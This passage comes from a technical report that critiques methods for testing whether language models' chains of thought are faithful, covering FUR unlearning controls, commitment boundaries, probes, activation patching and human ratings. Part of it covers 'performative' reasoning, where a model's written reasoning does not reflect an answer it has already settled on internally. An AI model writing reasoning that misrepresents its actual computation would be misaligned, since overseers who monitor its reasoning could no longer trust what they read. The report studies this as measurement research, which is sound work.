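In the refraction example, unlearning either the real step 3 or the irrelevant sentence changed the answer, so the question adds 1 to both scores and nothing to the difference, even though the model may well have used step 3. The 14.2-point gap is the share of chains where the answer changed only when real steps were unlearned, minus the share where it changed only when the control was unlearned, so it does not estimate how many chains are faithful.

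A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that unlearning changes an answer either through general disturbance, with probability d, or by removing content the model needs, with probability c, and that the two are independent. Then

FF-hard = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − c), so c = (FF-hard − d) / (1 − d)

If we set d to the irrelevant-step averages, c is about 18% for the 8B model and 40% for the 3B model, while subtraction gives 14 and 22 points. c would be higher still if both effects tend to change the answers to the same fragile questions. Subtraction removes more of a real effect when the control score is high, so comparing Δ between models is risky.

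Mitsuhashi and colleagues themselves say it is debatable whether the difference removes only the effect of unlearning. The controls may shift the balance of knowledge in the weights in unnatural ways, and two sentences of the same length may change the weights by different amounts. A model could also work out the original meaning of a shuffled sentence. For larger models, they doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the effect of unlearning from the contribution of the knowledge.

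The problem with shuffled sentences seems serious to me. The words "eyeglasses", "refracts" and "light" suggest the fact in step 3 in any order, so the word-shuffle control may remove some of the content it should leave intact. The irrelevant-step control has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't affect what the model knows about the topic. The two controls produce similar results for the 8B model. For the 3B model on ARC-Challenge, the gap is 31.8 points with one control and 11.6 with the other, so the choice of control determines whether the step's content looks important.

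Unlearning step 3 could also change the answer for a more mechanical reason, without the model losing any knowledge about light. The step contains "(A)", and FUR reads the direct answer as the letter after an opening bracket. If the software tags that A as a noun, FUR trains the model not to write A in almost the same position where it later has to answer.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues checked whether unlearning irrelevant sentences also erased the real steps. It lowered the real step's probability by only 11% of the reduction from unlearning that step directly, and specificity mostly stayed above 95%. They also compared the chains the 8B model wrote before and after unlearning, using a word-overlap score where 1 means identical wording. The score was 0.45 after unlearning a real step and 0.56 after unlearning an irrelevant sentence, so unlearning an irrelevant sentence also changes much of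 the chain's wording. This weakens the argument that a new chain of thought confirms the old step's role, although word overlap does not show which option a chain supports.

The same uncertainty applies to other studies that use the method. Zaman and Srivastava applied FUR to chains that had followed a planted hint without mentioning it, using the learning rates that Tutek and colleagues had chosen for the LLaMA models. In every combination of dataset and hint, they found that at least half of the eligible chains from LLaMA-3B contained a faithful step. But on OpenBookQA and StrategyQA, which both studies used, unlearning irrelevant sentences changed about 42% of that model's answers even without a hint. Hinted answers may be even easier to change, since the model chose a different answer without the hint. Some of these chains are probably faithful, but "at least half" is hard to interpret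 without a baseline.

### Stronger training changes more answers

FF-hard also depends heavily on the learning rate. Before their main experiments, Tutek and colleagues tried several rates on 30 questions from each dataset. The table shows their results for LLaMA-3B on ARC-Challenge. The last column, added for this report, extends the estimate of accidental changes to each rate. It assumes seven steps, and that unlearning each one changes the answer as often as it changes the answer to a held-out question.

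| Learning rate | Efficacy | Specificity | FF-hard | Expected by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 1.6% | 97.0% | 10.0% | 19% |
| 0.00001 | 6.5% | 97.7% | 30.0% | 15% |
| 0.00003 (chosen) | 31.3% | 97.4% | 76.7% | 17% |
| 0.0001 | 69.3% | 81.2% | 96.7% | 77% |

The same chains score as 10% or 97% faithful depending on the learning rate, a setting that has nothing to do with the chains. At the highest rate, most of the changes could be accidental. The middle rows are better evidence for FUR, because the score rises from 30% to 77% with almost no loss of specificity. The answer to the tested question becomes easier to change while answers to other questions stay stable. This could be because the model lost the relevant knowledge or because unlearning disturbed the question's own context.

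The 95% specificity rule doesn't solve this problem, because the rates tested were few and far apart. For Phi-3 on ARC-Challenge, the chosen rate gave a score of 53.3% in the trial. The next rate up gave 76.7% with a specificity of 93.7%, so a slightly looser threshold would have made Phi-3 look much more faithful.

In the five-dataset version of the paper, efficacy and FF-hard had a correlation of 0.889 across all the trial runs. Tutek and colleagues argue from this that unlearning must be targeting information relevant to the prediction, since otherwise the answers would not change. The correlation also leads them to expect that more precise unlearning methods will confirm faithfulness in more cases.

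But each point in the correlation is one combination of model, dataset and learning rate. Raising the learning rate makes the unlearned sentence less likely and also disturbs the weights more, so efficacy and answer changes would rise together even if the content of the sentence made no difference. The correlation is consistent with both this explanation and the one Tutek and colleagues prefer.

In the controls, answers changed even when unlearning had very little efficacy. For LLaMA-8B on the two science sets, 11% of the usual efficacy would be about 4%. When Tutek and colleagues unlearned real steps weakly enough to get that efficacy, 7% to 13% of answers changed. Unlearning irrelevant sentences at the full learning rate changed 22% to 24%. The samples are small, but the strength of the training seems to affect answers separately from how much of the step it removes.

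Efficacy is also an uncertain sign of forgetting. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a case in which the probability of the target text fell from 0.98 to 0.06, yet the model's responses still contained the private information. In another case, gradient ascent left a model repeating words such as "always", which also produced very low scores that looked like success. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations before and after unlearning and found little change in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. The differences were mainly near the output, which suggests that the model still encoded the knowledge but had become less likely to express it. FUR may behave differently because it trains a matrix in every layer, but a drop in a sentence's probability is not enough to show that the model has forgotten the fact.

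### Longer chains have more chances to count

Longer chains also score higher on FF-hard in the control tasks. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that the score rises with the number of steps whether the sentences are real, irrelevant or shuffled. Much of the increase therefore need not reflect richer or more faithful reasoning.

If the steps acted independently, with s the share of steps that change the answer and n the number of steps, the share of chains with at least one such step would be

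1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

The next table applies this formula to the ARC-Challenge figures from Tutek and colleagues, who do not make this calculation. The results are approximate because they rely on average chain lengths, which include questions that FUR excludes.

| Model | Steps per chain | Steps that change the answer | Chains predicted | Chains observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-8B | 4.4 | 19.8% | 62% | 39.6% |
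| LLaMA-3B | 7.3 | 23.8% | 86% | 64.4% |
| Mistral-2 | 3.7 | 23.3% | 62% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3 | 7.8 | 16.2% | 75% | 39.1% |

Every prediction is more than 20 points too high. Variation in chain length would lower the predictions somewhat, but probably not by that much, so the changes must cluster in certain questions for all four models.

The results for irrelevant steps suggest that much of this clustering comes from questions where the model's original answer was only slightly more probable than another, rather than from chains with several essential steps. Comparing the original answer's probability in chains with and without answer-changing steps would help settle this.

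Sun and colleagues replace FF-hard with the share of steps that change the answer, so long chains no longer score higher because they have more steps. This doesn't remove the disturbance from unlearning, since a step still counts if unlearning it changes the answer by accident. But they also sample up to 40 chains for the same question and compare their scores. This is useful because a question whose answer is easy to disturb is equally easy to disturb for every chain.

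### Controls for a convincing result

To show that a model used a particular step, researchers would need to compare unlearning that step with unlearning several irrelevant sentences. If unlearning step 3 lowered the probability of eyeglasses by more than unlearning 19 out of 20 irrelevant sentences did, chance would be an unlikely explanation. FF-soft suits this comparison better than FF-hard because it would still show a difference when unlearning the step and unlearning an irrelevant sentence both change the answer. Researchers should choose irrelevant sentences that match the step in length and in how much unlearning them changes the weights.

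Neither existing control tests a sentence that is true and on topic but absent from the chain, such as "Mirrors reflect light." If unlearning that sentence changed the answer as often as unlearning step 1 did, FUR would be detecting the step's topic rather than the step itself.

Running the controls at every learning rate would test the two readings of the efficacy correlation. If Tutek and colleagues are right, the score for irrelevant sentences should stay low until specificity starts to fall. If general disturbance is responsible, that score should rise along with the score for real steps. Researchers could also ask the altered model what "refract" means, using wording that doesn't appear in the chain, to test whether it has lost the definition or only become less likely to write one particular sentence.

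All this would be slow but feasible. At about six seconds each, 20 control sentences would add about two minutes per step, or around 50 hours for a dataset that now takes two and a half hours.

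## Signals inside the model

Researchers can also use signals from inside the model to study how a step contributes to the answer. They can measure the probability of each answer after every step, decode the model's activations, or trace which earlier sentences the model draws on. These methods can show when an answer becomes settled and which steps later computation uses. But a signal can predict the answer without affecting it, so researchers have to intervene on the signal to show that the model uses it.

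### When the answer settles

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning chains after every sentence and had the model answer immediately, as in the truncation test. They measured its confidence from the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token.

The base-16 problem from *Thought Anchors*, where the model changes its answer from 20 to 19, shows what the researchers were looking for. The probabilities below are invented.

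| Chain cut after | p(20) | p(19) | Rise in p(19) since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.40 | 0.10 | |
| Sentence 8 (calculates 20) | 0.90 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Sentence 13 (plans the conversion) | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Sentence 33 (states the decimal value) | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Sentence 41 (calculates 19) | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Sentence 59 (confirms the arithmetic) | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

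Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary, which here is sentence 41. Resampling showed that sentence 13 is also important, but the commitment boundary does not show this, and neither does the forced-answer measure.

Every chain has a largest rise in confidence, so the evidence for a sharp transition is how much larger that rise is than the others. In gpt-oss-20b's chains on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through this model's chains, depending on the dataset, but only 13% to 23% of the way through those of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. Scalena and colleagues report that in every chain, confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its level without a chain and its level with the full chain. This is weaker than their claim that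 later steps don't change the answer's probability.

The paper's main formula defines confidence as the probability of whichever answer is most likely at that point, while an appendix uses the probability of the final answer. In the table, the most likely answer's probability rises most at sentence 8, so the main formula would place the boundary at a guess the model later abandons. This may be rare in practice, because in a test on AIME problems the text up to the boundary always led the model to its final answer.

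In that test, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains by up to 5. When they changed a fifth of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs if the changes came before the boundary and 95% if they came after it. When they changed half, it stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. These interventions aren't evenly matched. The researchers removed everything after the boundary when they altered the early text, so the model had no later steps to help it recover, but they kept the early text intact when they altered the later text. Even then, changing half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model was still using that text to some extent.

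The results apply only to questions where a chain helped. Scalena and colleagues dropped chains if the model was already right without one or if the chain raised the model's confidence by less than 0.5, which would have excluded the refraction question.

### Stopping at the boundary

Finding the boundary this way requires the model to give a separate answer after every sentence. To find it with less computation, Scalena and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that make predictions from a model's activations. They used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each of the most recent sentences. After every sentence, the probe predicts whether the model has no confident answer, a temporary guess or its final answer. The researchers trained the probes on MATH-500 and stopped the reasoning once a probe had predicted "final answer" twice in a row.

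| Model, on MATH-500 | Typical share of chain saved | Stopped before the boundary | Never detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 35% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 55% | 16% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 2% | 0% |

The paper's headline saving of "up to 55%" is the Gemma figure, which Qwen also reached on one other dataset. The paper's conclusion gives 35%. The effect on performance seems too large to call negligible, as the abstract does. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the first "final answer" prediction saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five such predictions in a row kept 98% of the accuracy but saved only 26% of the tokens. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%.

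The probe's prediction is a correlation, and stopping the chain is an intervention that tests whether the model needed the remaining steps. The probe was trained on labels from the truncation test, so it isn't independent evidence that the boundary exists.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its chain: an attention probe, a forced answer, and a monitor. The monitor was another language model that read only the text, with instructions to abstain if the text did not yet indicate an answer. They mainly studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B.

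On MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the chain, well before the monitor could predict the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident but its text doesn't show this. They measure it as the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy improve. For DeepSeek-R1, this gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and still 0.227 on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

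One MMLU question asked what "New World Order" meant. From the first step, the probe assigned over 90% probability to DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. This reasoning looks performative, but conscientiously checking the alternatives to a strong hunch would produce the same pattern, so the gap between probe and monitor can't distinguish the two.

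Boppana and colleagues also say that backtracking and sudden realisations occur almost exclusively in responses where the probe's confidence shifts, but their counts show a weaker pattern. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 0.020 such steps per step of reasoning when the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, and 0.045 otherwise.

Boppana and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the question in explaining how early an answer settles, while Scalena and colleagues emphasise the model family. Their different choices of questions may explain much of this disagreement. Scalena and colleagues removed questions the model could already answer without a chain of thought, and Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text on such questions.

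Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the same mismatch in nine models. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output calculation to activations from earlier layers to see what it would predict there. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 0.3, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. Commitment and text agreed at 61.9% of steps. A threshold of 0.3 is low because other answers could still have a combined probability of almost 0.7, although results were similar at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5.

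Li and colleagues then intervened on the signal. If h is an activation and d is the direction that raises the answer's logit, they replaced h with

h′ = h − α(h · d)d

Setting α to 1 removes the signal along the answer's direction. The tests used α values of 1, 3, 5 and 10, and the reported results are for whichever had the largest effect. In a 32-billion-parameter model tested on 20 questions, the intervention changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases. But an α of 10 reverses the signal and makes it nine times as large, so a changed answer is weaker evidence that the model had been relying on the signal than it would be with an α of 1.

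### What a readable answer leaves open

A probe may be detecting the word a model is about to write rather than the model's decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. They took 353 correct chains in which Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate before the right one, and read its activations just before the wrong name. One probe predicted the name that came next with 96.6% accuracy. Another, trained to predict the final answer from the same activations, was 22.1% accurate, close to chance.

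This objection probably doesn't refute *Reasoning Theater*. When Han, Kim and Jeon tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe that had access to all the reasoning so far, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next candidate. The model, task and probe all differed from those in the first experiment, so they could not tell which change reversed the result.

Even a probe that reads the model's current preference correctly can't show whether that preference will last. In another example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% confidence in an answer that followed the rules of Python 2. At step 38, it identified the question as being about Python 3 and changed its answer. Stopping at 90% confidence would have produced the wrong answer. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) makes a similar point about models that reason in activations instead of words, where an answer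 can become readable before later steps have stabilised the decision.

The commitment boundary also makes checking look less useful than it is. A check that finds no mistake barely changes the probability, while one that finds a mistake changes the answer, which usually moves the boundary to that check or later. The text after the boundary therefore contains mostly checks that found nothing. Until the chain is complete, there is no way to tell which checks the model could skip. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the text after the boundary as useless, since it might, for example, support later turns of a conversation.

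Steering gives stronger evidence than decoding because it tests whether a signal affects the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that simple probes could predict a model's answer before it wrote any reasoning, and that shifting the activations along the probe's direction changed the answer. The early signal can therefore influence the answer, but this doesn't show that it bypasses the reasoning. The steered model still writes a chain of thought, and steering may change the answer by changing that chain.

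### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching, which Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared with text edits, can also trace how information moves through a model. Suppose a researcher changes "refraction" to "reflection" in the example question, which changes the model's answer from eyeglasses to mirrors. The researcher then reruns the changed question with one activation replaced by its value from the original run, and measures how much of the lost probability of eyeglasses returns.

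| Run | p(eyeglasses) | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.80 | |
| Changed question | 0.10 | |
| Changed, original activation at the changed word, early layer | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Changed, original activation at the last token, early layer | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Changed, original activation at the last token, late layer | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The pattern suggests that the deciding information starts at the changed word and reaches the last token by the later layers.

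In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) used patching to score explanations that Gemma-2 models wrote after answering. They patched every layer and position from the changed words onwards, and measured the effects on the answer and on the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity between the two patterns of effects. On a set of common-sense questions, training the 9-billion-parameter model to follow instructions raised its score from 0.18 to 0.39.

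Each patch is an intervention, but the score only measures whether the answer and the explanation are sensitive to similar parts of the input. Some similarity is likely whenever an explanation discusses the option the model has just chosen. The method also gives each explanation a single score, so it can't rank individual steps. A later paper, *Bypassing the Rationale*, patches the tokens of the reasoning chain itself and compares the drop in performance with the drop from matched control patches.

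Patching can also test whether a model uses what a probe decodes. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes that accurately read the carries in long additions from the activations of Olmo-3-7B. Dalton then copied in activations from a problem with the opposite carry, choosing pairs where this should change exactly one digit of the answer. Patching never produced the predicted answer in 64 test pairs. A method that learned which part of the activation to swap succeeded in at most 12.5% of pairs. The probes' accuracy therefore didn't indicate whether changing the activations would change the sum. These failures don't prove that the model ignores the carries, because it may store them in a more distributed form than these methods can reach.

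### Where in the chain a step comes

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether later steps matter less. They used school mathematics, a bracket-matching task, and logic puzzles about invented categories, with 100 examples of each. For each example, they corrupted one step, for instance by changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, cut everything after it, and had the model answer. Their score compares the correct answer's lead over its best rival, measured in logits:

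NLDD = 100 × (lead with clean chain − lead with corrupted chain) / |lead with clean chain|

The score is 75 if the lead falls from 4 to 1, and −50 if it rises from 4 to 6. Ye and colleagues first divide every lead by a constant for each model, which is meant to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out of the score.

The table gives the average score and the step where corruption did the most damage, leaving out the first step.

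| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (8 steps) | 96.7, step 6 | 96.1, step 5 | 61.5, step 6 |
| Brackets (12 steps) | 3.0, step 11 | 9.5, step 11 | 12.5, step 9 |
| Logic (16 steps) | 20.6, step 16 | 84.3, step 16 | −52.5, step 11 |

One paper concludes that a step's influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a chain, after which further steps add little or do harm. However, the peaks in its table range from 63% to 100%. On the logic puzzles, two of the three models peaked at the last step, which left no later steps in which to see a decline. A general "reasoning horizon" therefore doesn't seem well supported.

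This is an intervention, but it combines corruption with truncation. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may only mean the earlier steps were already enough. In arithmetic, corrupting a late step also puts a wrong number right before the answer, leaving the model no room to correct it.

Gemma's score is negative because its lead for the correct answer grew when the researchers corrupted the chain. It answered 99% of these puzzles correctly, so it probably didn't need the written reasoning. However, the answers were true or false, and a corrupted step such as "No wumpus is a zumpus" might push a model towards "false" whether or not it follows the argument. On the bracket task, probes predicted the nesting depth from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy, although the model got every answer wrong.

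### Attention between steps

Each attention head in a transformer assigns weights that determine how much each token draws on every earlier token. Bogdan and colleagues averaged these weights over whole sentences to find which sentences received the most attention from later ones, ignoring pairs fewer than four sentences apart. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated on a few sentences. Plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks received the most attention from these heads, and calculations received little.

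Attention scores are correlational and agree only weakly with resampling results. Sentences that received more attention tended to have more effect on later sentences when the researchers resampled them, but the average rank correlation was 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This comparison measured effects on later text, not on the final answer. Position also distorts the scores, because sentences late in a chain share attention with more earlier text but are closer to the text that follows them.

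Bogdan and colleagues switched off 512 of the model's 1,920 attention heads. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they chose receiver heads, and to 37% when they chose mostly random heads from the same layers. With 256 heads off, the two conditions differed by only about four percentage points. This suggests that receiver heads matter somewhat more than others, but it doesn't show that the sentences they attend to are the important ones.

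Attention suppression tests a sentence's influence more directly. The researchers kept the text of the chain fixed, blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence, and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. In the base-16 problem, the test linked sentence 12, where the model doubts the answer of 20, to sentence 43, where it notes that the new calculation gives 19.

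The average rank correlation between suppression and resampling was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because suppression measures only the direct link between two sentences. It also misses a result that the chain restates elsewhere, because the model can still attend to the copy. Models do not normally read text with one sentence blocked out, so some of the change may come from the disruption itself.

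Dalton applied a similar test to addition. Steps that used a carry influenced the model's predictions more after preference training and after reinforcement learning than after the initial supervised training. But the preference-trained model was no more accurate with a chain of thought than without one, so the steps' greater influence had not made its reasoning more useful.

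## Human ratings of support and the effect of filtering

Tutek and colleagues also asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the model's answer. The ratings correlated only weakly with FF-soft, the drop in the original answer's probability when the model unlearns the step. The correlation nearly doubled when the researchers excluded one group of steps.

### How people rated the steps

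Fifteen volunteers, all master's or doctoral students familiar with language-processing research, rated 100 steps. The steps came from two models, LLaMA-3B and LLaMA-8B, and two datasets, ARC-Challenge and StrategyQA. Each volunteer rated six or seven steps, and each step received only one rating.

The volunteers first read guidelines and two examples. For each step, they saw the question, the options, the predicted answer and the whole chain, with the step highlighted. They then chose one of five labels, from "Not Supportive At All" (1) to "Fully Supportive" (5).

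One question was whether George Washington's own speeches could have been recorded live to a compact disc. The chain has three steps: Washington lived from 1732 to 1799; the first compact discs appeared in the 1980s, more than 180 years after his death; so a live recording would not have been possible.

Tutek and colleagues sorted their steps into four groups by FF-soft. They then drew 15 high-scoring steps, 5 moderate ones and 5 negative ones from each of the four combinations of model and dataset, so the resulting 100 steps are not a random sample of all the steps they had.

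| Group | Effect of unlearning on the answer's probability | Steps rated |
|---|---|---|
| High | Falls by more than 0.50 | 60 |
| Moderate | Falls by 0.25 to 0.50 | 20 |
| Neutral | Changes by less than 0.25 either way | 0 |
| Negative | Rises by at least 0.25 | 20 |

High-scoring steps are much more common in this sample than in the chains. StrategyQA has only two options, so a fall of more than 0.50 always changes the answer. Unlearning a single step changed the answer there for about 14% of LLaMA-8B's steps and 27% of LLaMA-3B's. The high group can't be larger than those shares, yet it made up 60% of the steps people rated.

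### The two correlations

Tutek and colleagues used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. If x is a step's FF-soft score, y is its rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

A step adds to the numerator if its score and rating are both above average or both below, and subtracts from it if one is above and the other below. The result is 1 if the points lie on a rising line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and about 0 if a straight line fits them no better than the average does.

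The first version of the FUR paper, *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025), reports a correlation of 0.15 between scores and human ratings of support across all 100 steps. The correlation was 0.27 (p < 0.02) after excluding the steps whose unlearning raised the answer's probability. This p-value means that if scores and ratings were unrelated, fewer than 2% of samples would give a correlation at least this far from zero.

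Both correlations are low. A linear fit to the scores accounts for about 2% of the variation in ratings for all the steps and 7% for the filtered ones (the squares of the correlations).

The correlations are also imprecise. The intervals below are this report's own calculations. They use a standard approximation that converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of steps, and converts the two ends back to r.

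| Steps included | Number | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rated steps | 100 | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.34 |
| Without the negative group | 80 | 0.27 | 0.05 to 0.46 |

The rise from 0.15 to 0.27 is weak evidence that the score agrees better with readers once the negative steps are removed, even though only the second interval excludes zero. The intervals overlap widely, and each includes the other's estimate.

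The same 80 steps appear in both rows, so checking whether the intervals overlap isn't a strict test. If we account for the shared steps and assume plausible average scores for each group, the rise of 0.12 has a standard error of about 0.12, so it could easily be due to chance.

The study by Tutek and colleagues was also too small to reliably detect a weak correlation. If the true correlation were 0.15, a study of 100 steps would find a statistically significant result only about a third of the time, and raising that to 80% would take roughly 350 steps. So the first result doesn't show that scores and ratings are unrelated, though it makes a strong relationship unlikely among steps sampled this way.

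### Which version came first

The 0.27 figure appears in the earlier version of the paper, dated 20 February 2025, which covers four datasets. The later version, which Tutek and colleagues published in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, covers five datasets and reports only the 0.15 figure.

The user study seems to be the same in both versions. The later version adds TruthfulQA to the main experiments but not to the steps people rated, so the new dataset can't be why the second correlation disappeared.

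The abstract of the first version says that the steps FUR identifies as important "do not align well with human notions" of plausibility. The published abstract does not mention human ratings, although the paper's conclusion still says that people do not find highly relevant steps plausible.

Leaving out the 0.27 removes a result that depended on a questionable filter, but also the only sign that the correlation is sensitive to the negative steps. Reporting both figures, with a reason for each, would have been more useful than reporting either alone.

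### How the filter can raise a correlation

A small invented example shows how much a filter like this can do.

| Step | FF-soft | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | 4 |
| B | −0.3 | 4 |
| C | 0.3 | 2 |
| D | 0.4 | 3 |
| E | 0.6 | 3 |
| F | 0.8 | 5 |

The correlation is −0.04 across all six steps and 0.93 after the filter removes A and B. Readers found these two steps mostly supportive, even though unlearning them made the answer more probable. Removing them raises the correlation without making any score or rating more accurate.

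Now suppose readers had given A and B a rating of 1 instead of 4, in agreement with their negative scores. The correlation would then be 0.93 with or without the filter. A filtered correlation of 0.93 can therefore occur both when the score agrees with readers over its whole range and when it disagrees with them badly whenever it is negative, and only the unfiltered correlation differs between the two cases.

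The real effect was much smaller, but the negative steps probably influenced it a lot. Removing 20 of 100 steps at random would typically move the correlation by about 0.05. Removing the negative steps matters more because their scores are far from the rest. If the average score was 0.75 in the high group, 0.38 in the moderate group and −0.4 in the negative group, about four-fifths of the variation in scores would come from the gap between the negative steps and the other 80.

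The two correlations therefore measure different things. The correlation of 0.15 mostly reflects whether readers rated steps with positive scores higher than steps with negative scores. The correlation of 0.27 covers only steps with positive scores and reflects whether readers gave higher ratings to those with larger scores.

Under the same assumptions, we can infer from the two correlations that readers rated the negative steps only about 0.15 standard deviations below the others on average, probably around a fifth of a point on the five-point scale. If that is right, readers see a step whose unlearning strongly favours the answer as almost as good a reason as a step whose unlearning strongly hurts it. This seems more interesting than either correlation, and the filter hides it.

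Removing the negative group raised the correlation, which is slightly odd because narrowing the range of a score usually lowers its correlation with anything else. If one straight line described all 100 steps, the correlation should have fallen to about 0.07. The rise suggests that the negative steps don't fit the same line as the others, but 0.07 is just inside the interval for the remaining 80 steps, so this could also be chance.

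### Whether the filter is justified

Tutek and colleagues left out the negative steps because the model is often uncertain in these cases. This follows partly from arithmetic, since unlearning can raise a probability by 0.25 only if it starts at 0.75 or lower. If the model answers a question directly with a probability of 0.95, no step for that question can be in the negative group, whatever the step contains.

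When a model gives competing answers similar probabilities, the disturbance from unlearning can raise or lower the answer's probability, so a score of −0.3 may be weak evidence about the step. This is a reasonable argument for distrusting the negative scores.

The reason for distrusting negative scores applies equally to some positive scores. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.6, and unlearning one step lowers this to 0.3 while unlearning another raises it to 0.9. Both changes may be noise, but the filter keeps the first step, which scores 0.3, and drops the second, which scores −0.3. If the aim is to remove unreliable scores, the filter should treat both steps the same way.

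Filtering on the model's original probability instead of the score would have the same problem. By the arithmetic above, keeping only questions where this probability was above 0.75 would also remove every step in the negative group. The correlation would again cover only positive scores, so it would be impossible to tell whether a change in it came from the model's greater certainty or from the missing negative scores.

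A better test would compare positive steps from questions where the model was uncertain with positive steps from questions where it was confident. If scores and ratings agreed only for the confident questions, uncertainty would be a good explanation for the low overall correlation. If they agreed about equally well for both, the explanation would have to involve the sign of the score. The existing data include only 80 positive steps, so they could give at best a rough answer.

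Researchers could also measure changes in log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which have no ceiling. A rise in p from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65 to the log odds, more than the 1.10 added by a rise from 0.50 to 0.75. FF-soft puts a step with the first rise in the neutral group and a step with the second in the negative group. The study may therefore have left out some steps that count against a confident answer, even before filtering.

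A more basic objection is that the filter selects steps by the same score the study is supposed to test. A step with a negative FUR score and a high reader rating is a case of disagreement, and a study of agreement should count it. The filter also removes disagreements in only one direction, since it keeps steps with high scores and low ratings.

The filtered figure is defensible for a developer who wants to show users the steps that FUR credits with supporting an answer, in order of importance. Steps with negative scores would never appear in that list, so 0.27 is a rough measure of whether the order makes sense to readers. It does not describe FF-soft as a whole, because that score can be negative.

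The p-value can be taken at face value only if the researchers chose the filter before seeing the ratings. If they tried it after finding a correlation of 0.15, the p-value is too low, because they could also have dropped the moderate steps, one of the models or one of the datasets, and one of these choices will often raise a weak correlation by chance.

### The missing neutral steps

None of the rated steps came from the neutral group, which probably contains most of the steps in the chains. In the refraction example, with the invented scores given earlier, step 3 (0.55) would be in the high group and step 1 (0.40) in the moderate group. Step 2, "Which object bends light?", scored −0.06, so it would be in the neutral group and nobody would have rated it. Readers would probably find it the least supportive of the three because it asserts nothing.

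If most neutral steps are like this, leaving them out understates the agreement between FUR and readers. But a step can also be neutral because the model can reach the answer in several ways, and such a step may still be an excellent reason for the answer. Including many of these steps would lower the correlation.

In the invented data, including neutral steps can raise or lower the correlation. Suppose we add two neutral steps, with scores of −0.1 and 0.1, to the original six. The correlation rises from −0.04 to 0.18 if readers rate both new steps 1, and falls to −0.19 if they rate both 5.

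Sampling only from the ends of the scale also tends to inflate a correlation, because it spreads the scores out. If scores in the full set of steps varied about half as much as in the sample, and the same linear relationship held in both, a correlation of 0.15 in the sample would correspond to about 0.08 in the full set. The sample leaves out the middle of the scale, so it can't be used to check whether the same relationship holds there. The 0.15 therefore applies to steps with large effects, not to FUR's scores in general.

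Tutek and colleagues sampled this way because they wanted to know how readers judged the steps that FUR identifies as important, and a random sample of 100 steps would have contained few with large scores. They could have kept the steps with large scores, added a group of neutral steps, and weighted each group by its share of all the steps.

### One rating for each step

Only one volunteer rated each step, so we can't tell how much two people would agree about it. A low rating might come from a weak step or a strict volunteer. Six or seven ratings per volunteer are too few to estimate how strict each person is, especially with no steps in common.

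Noise in either measure makes the observed correlation smaller than the true one. A standard formula for this is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of ratings)

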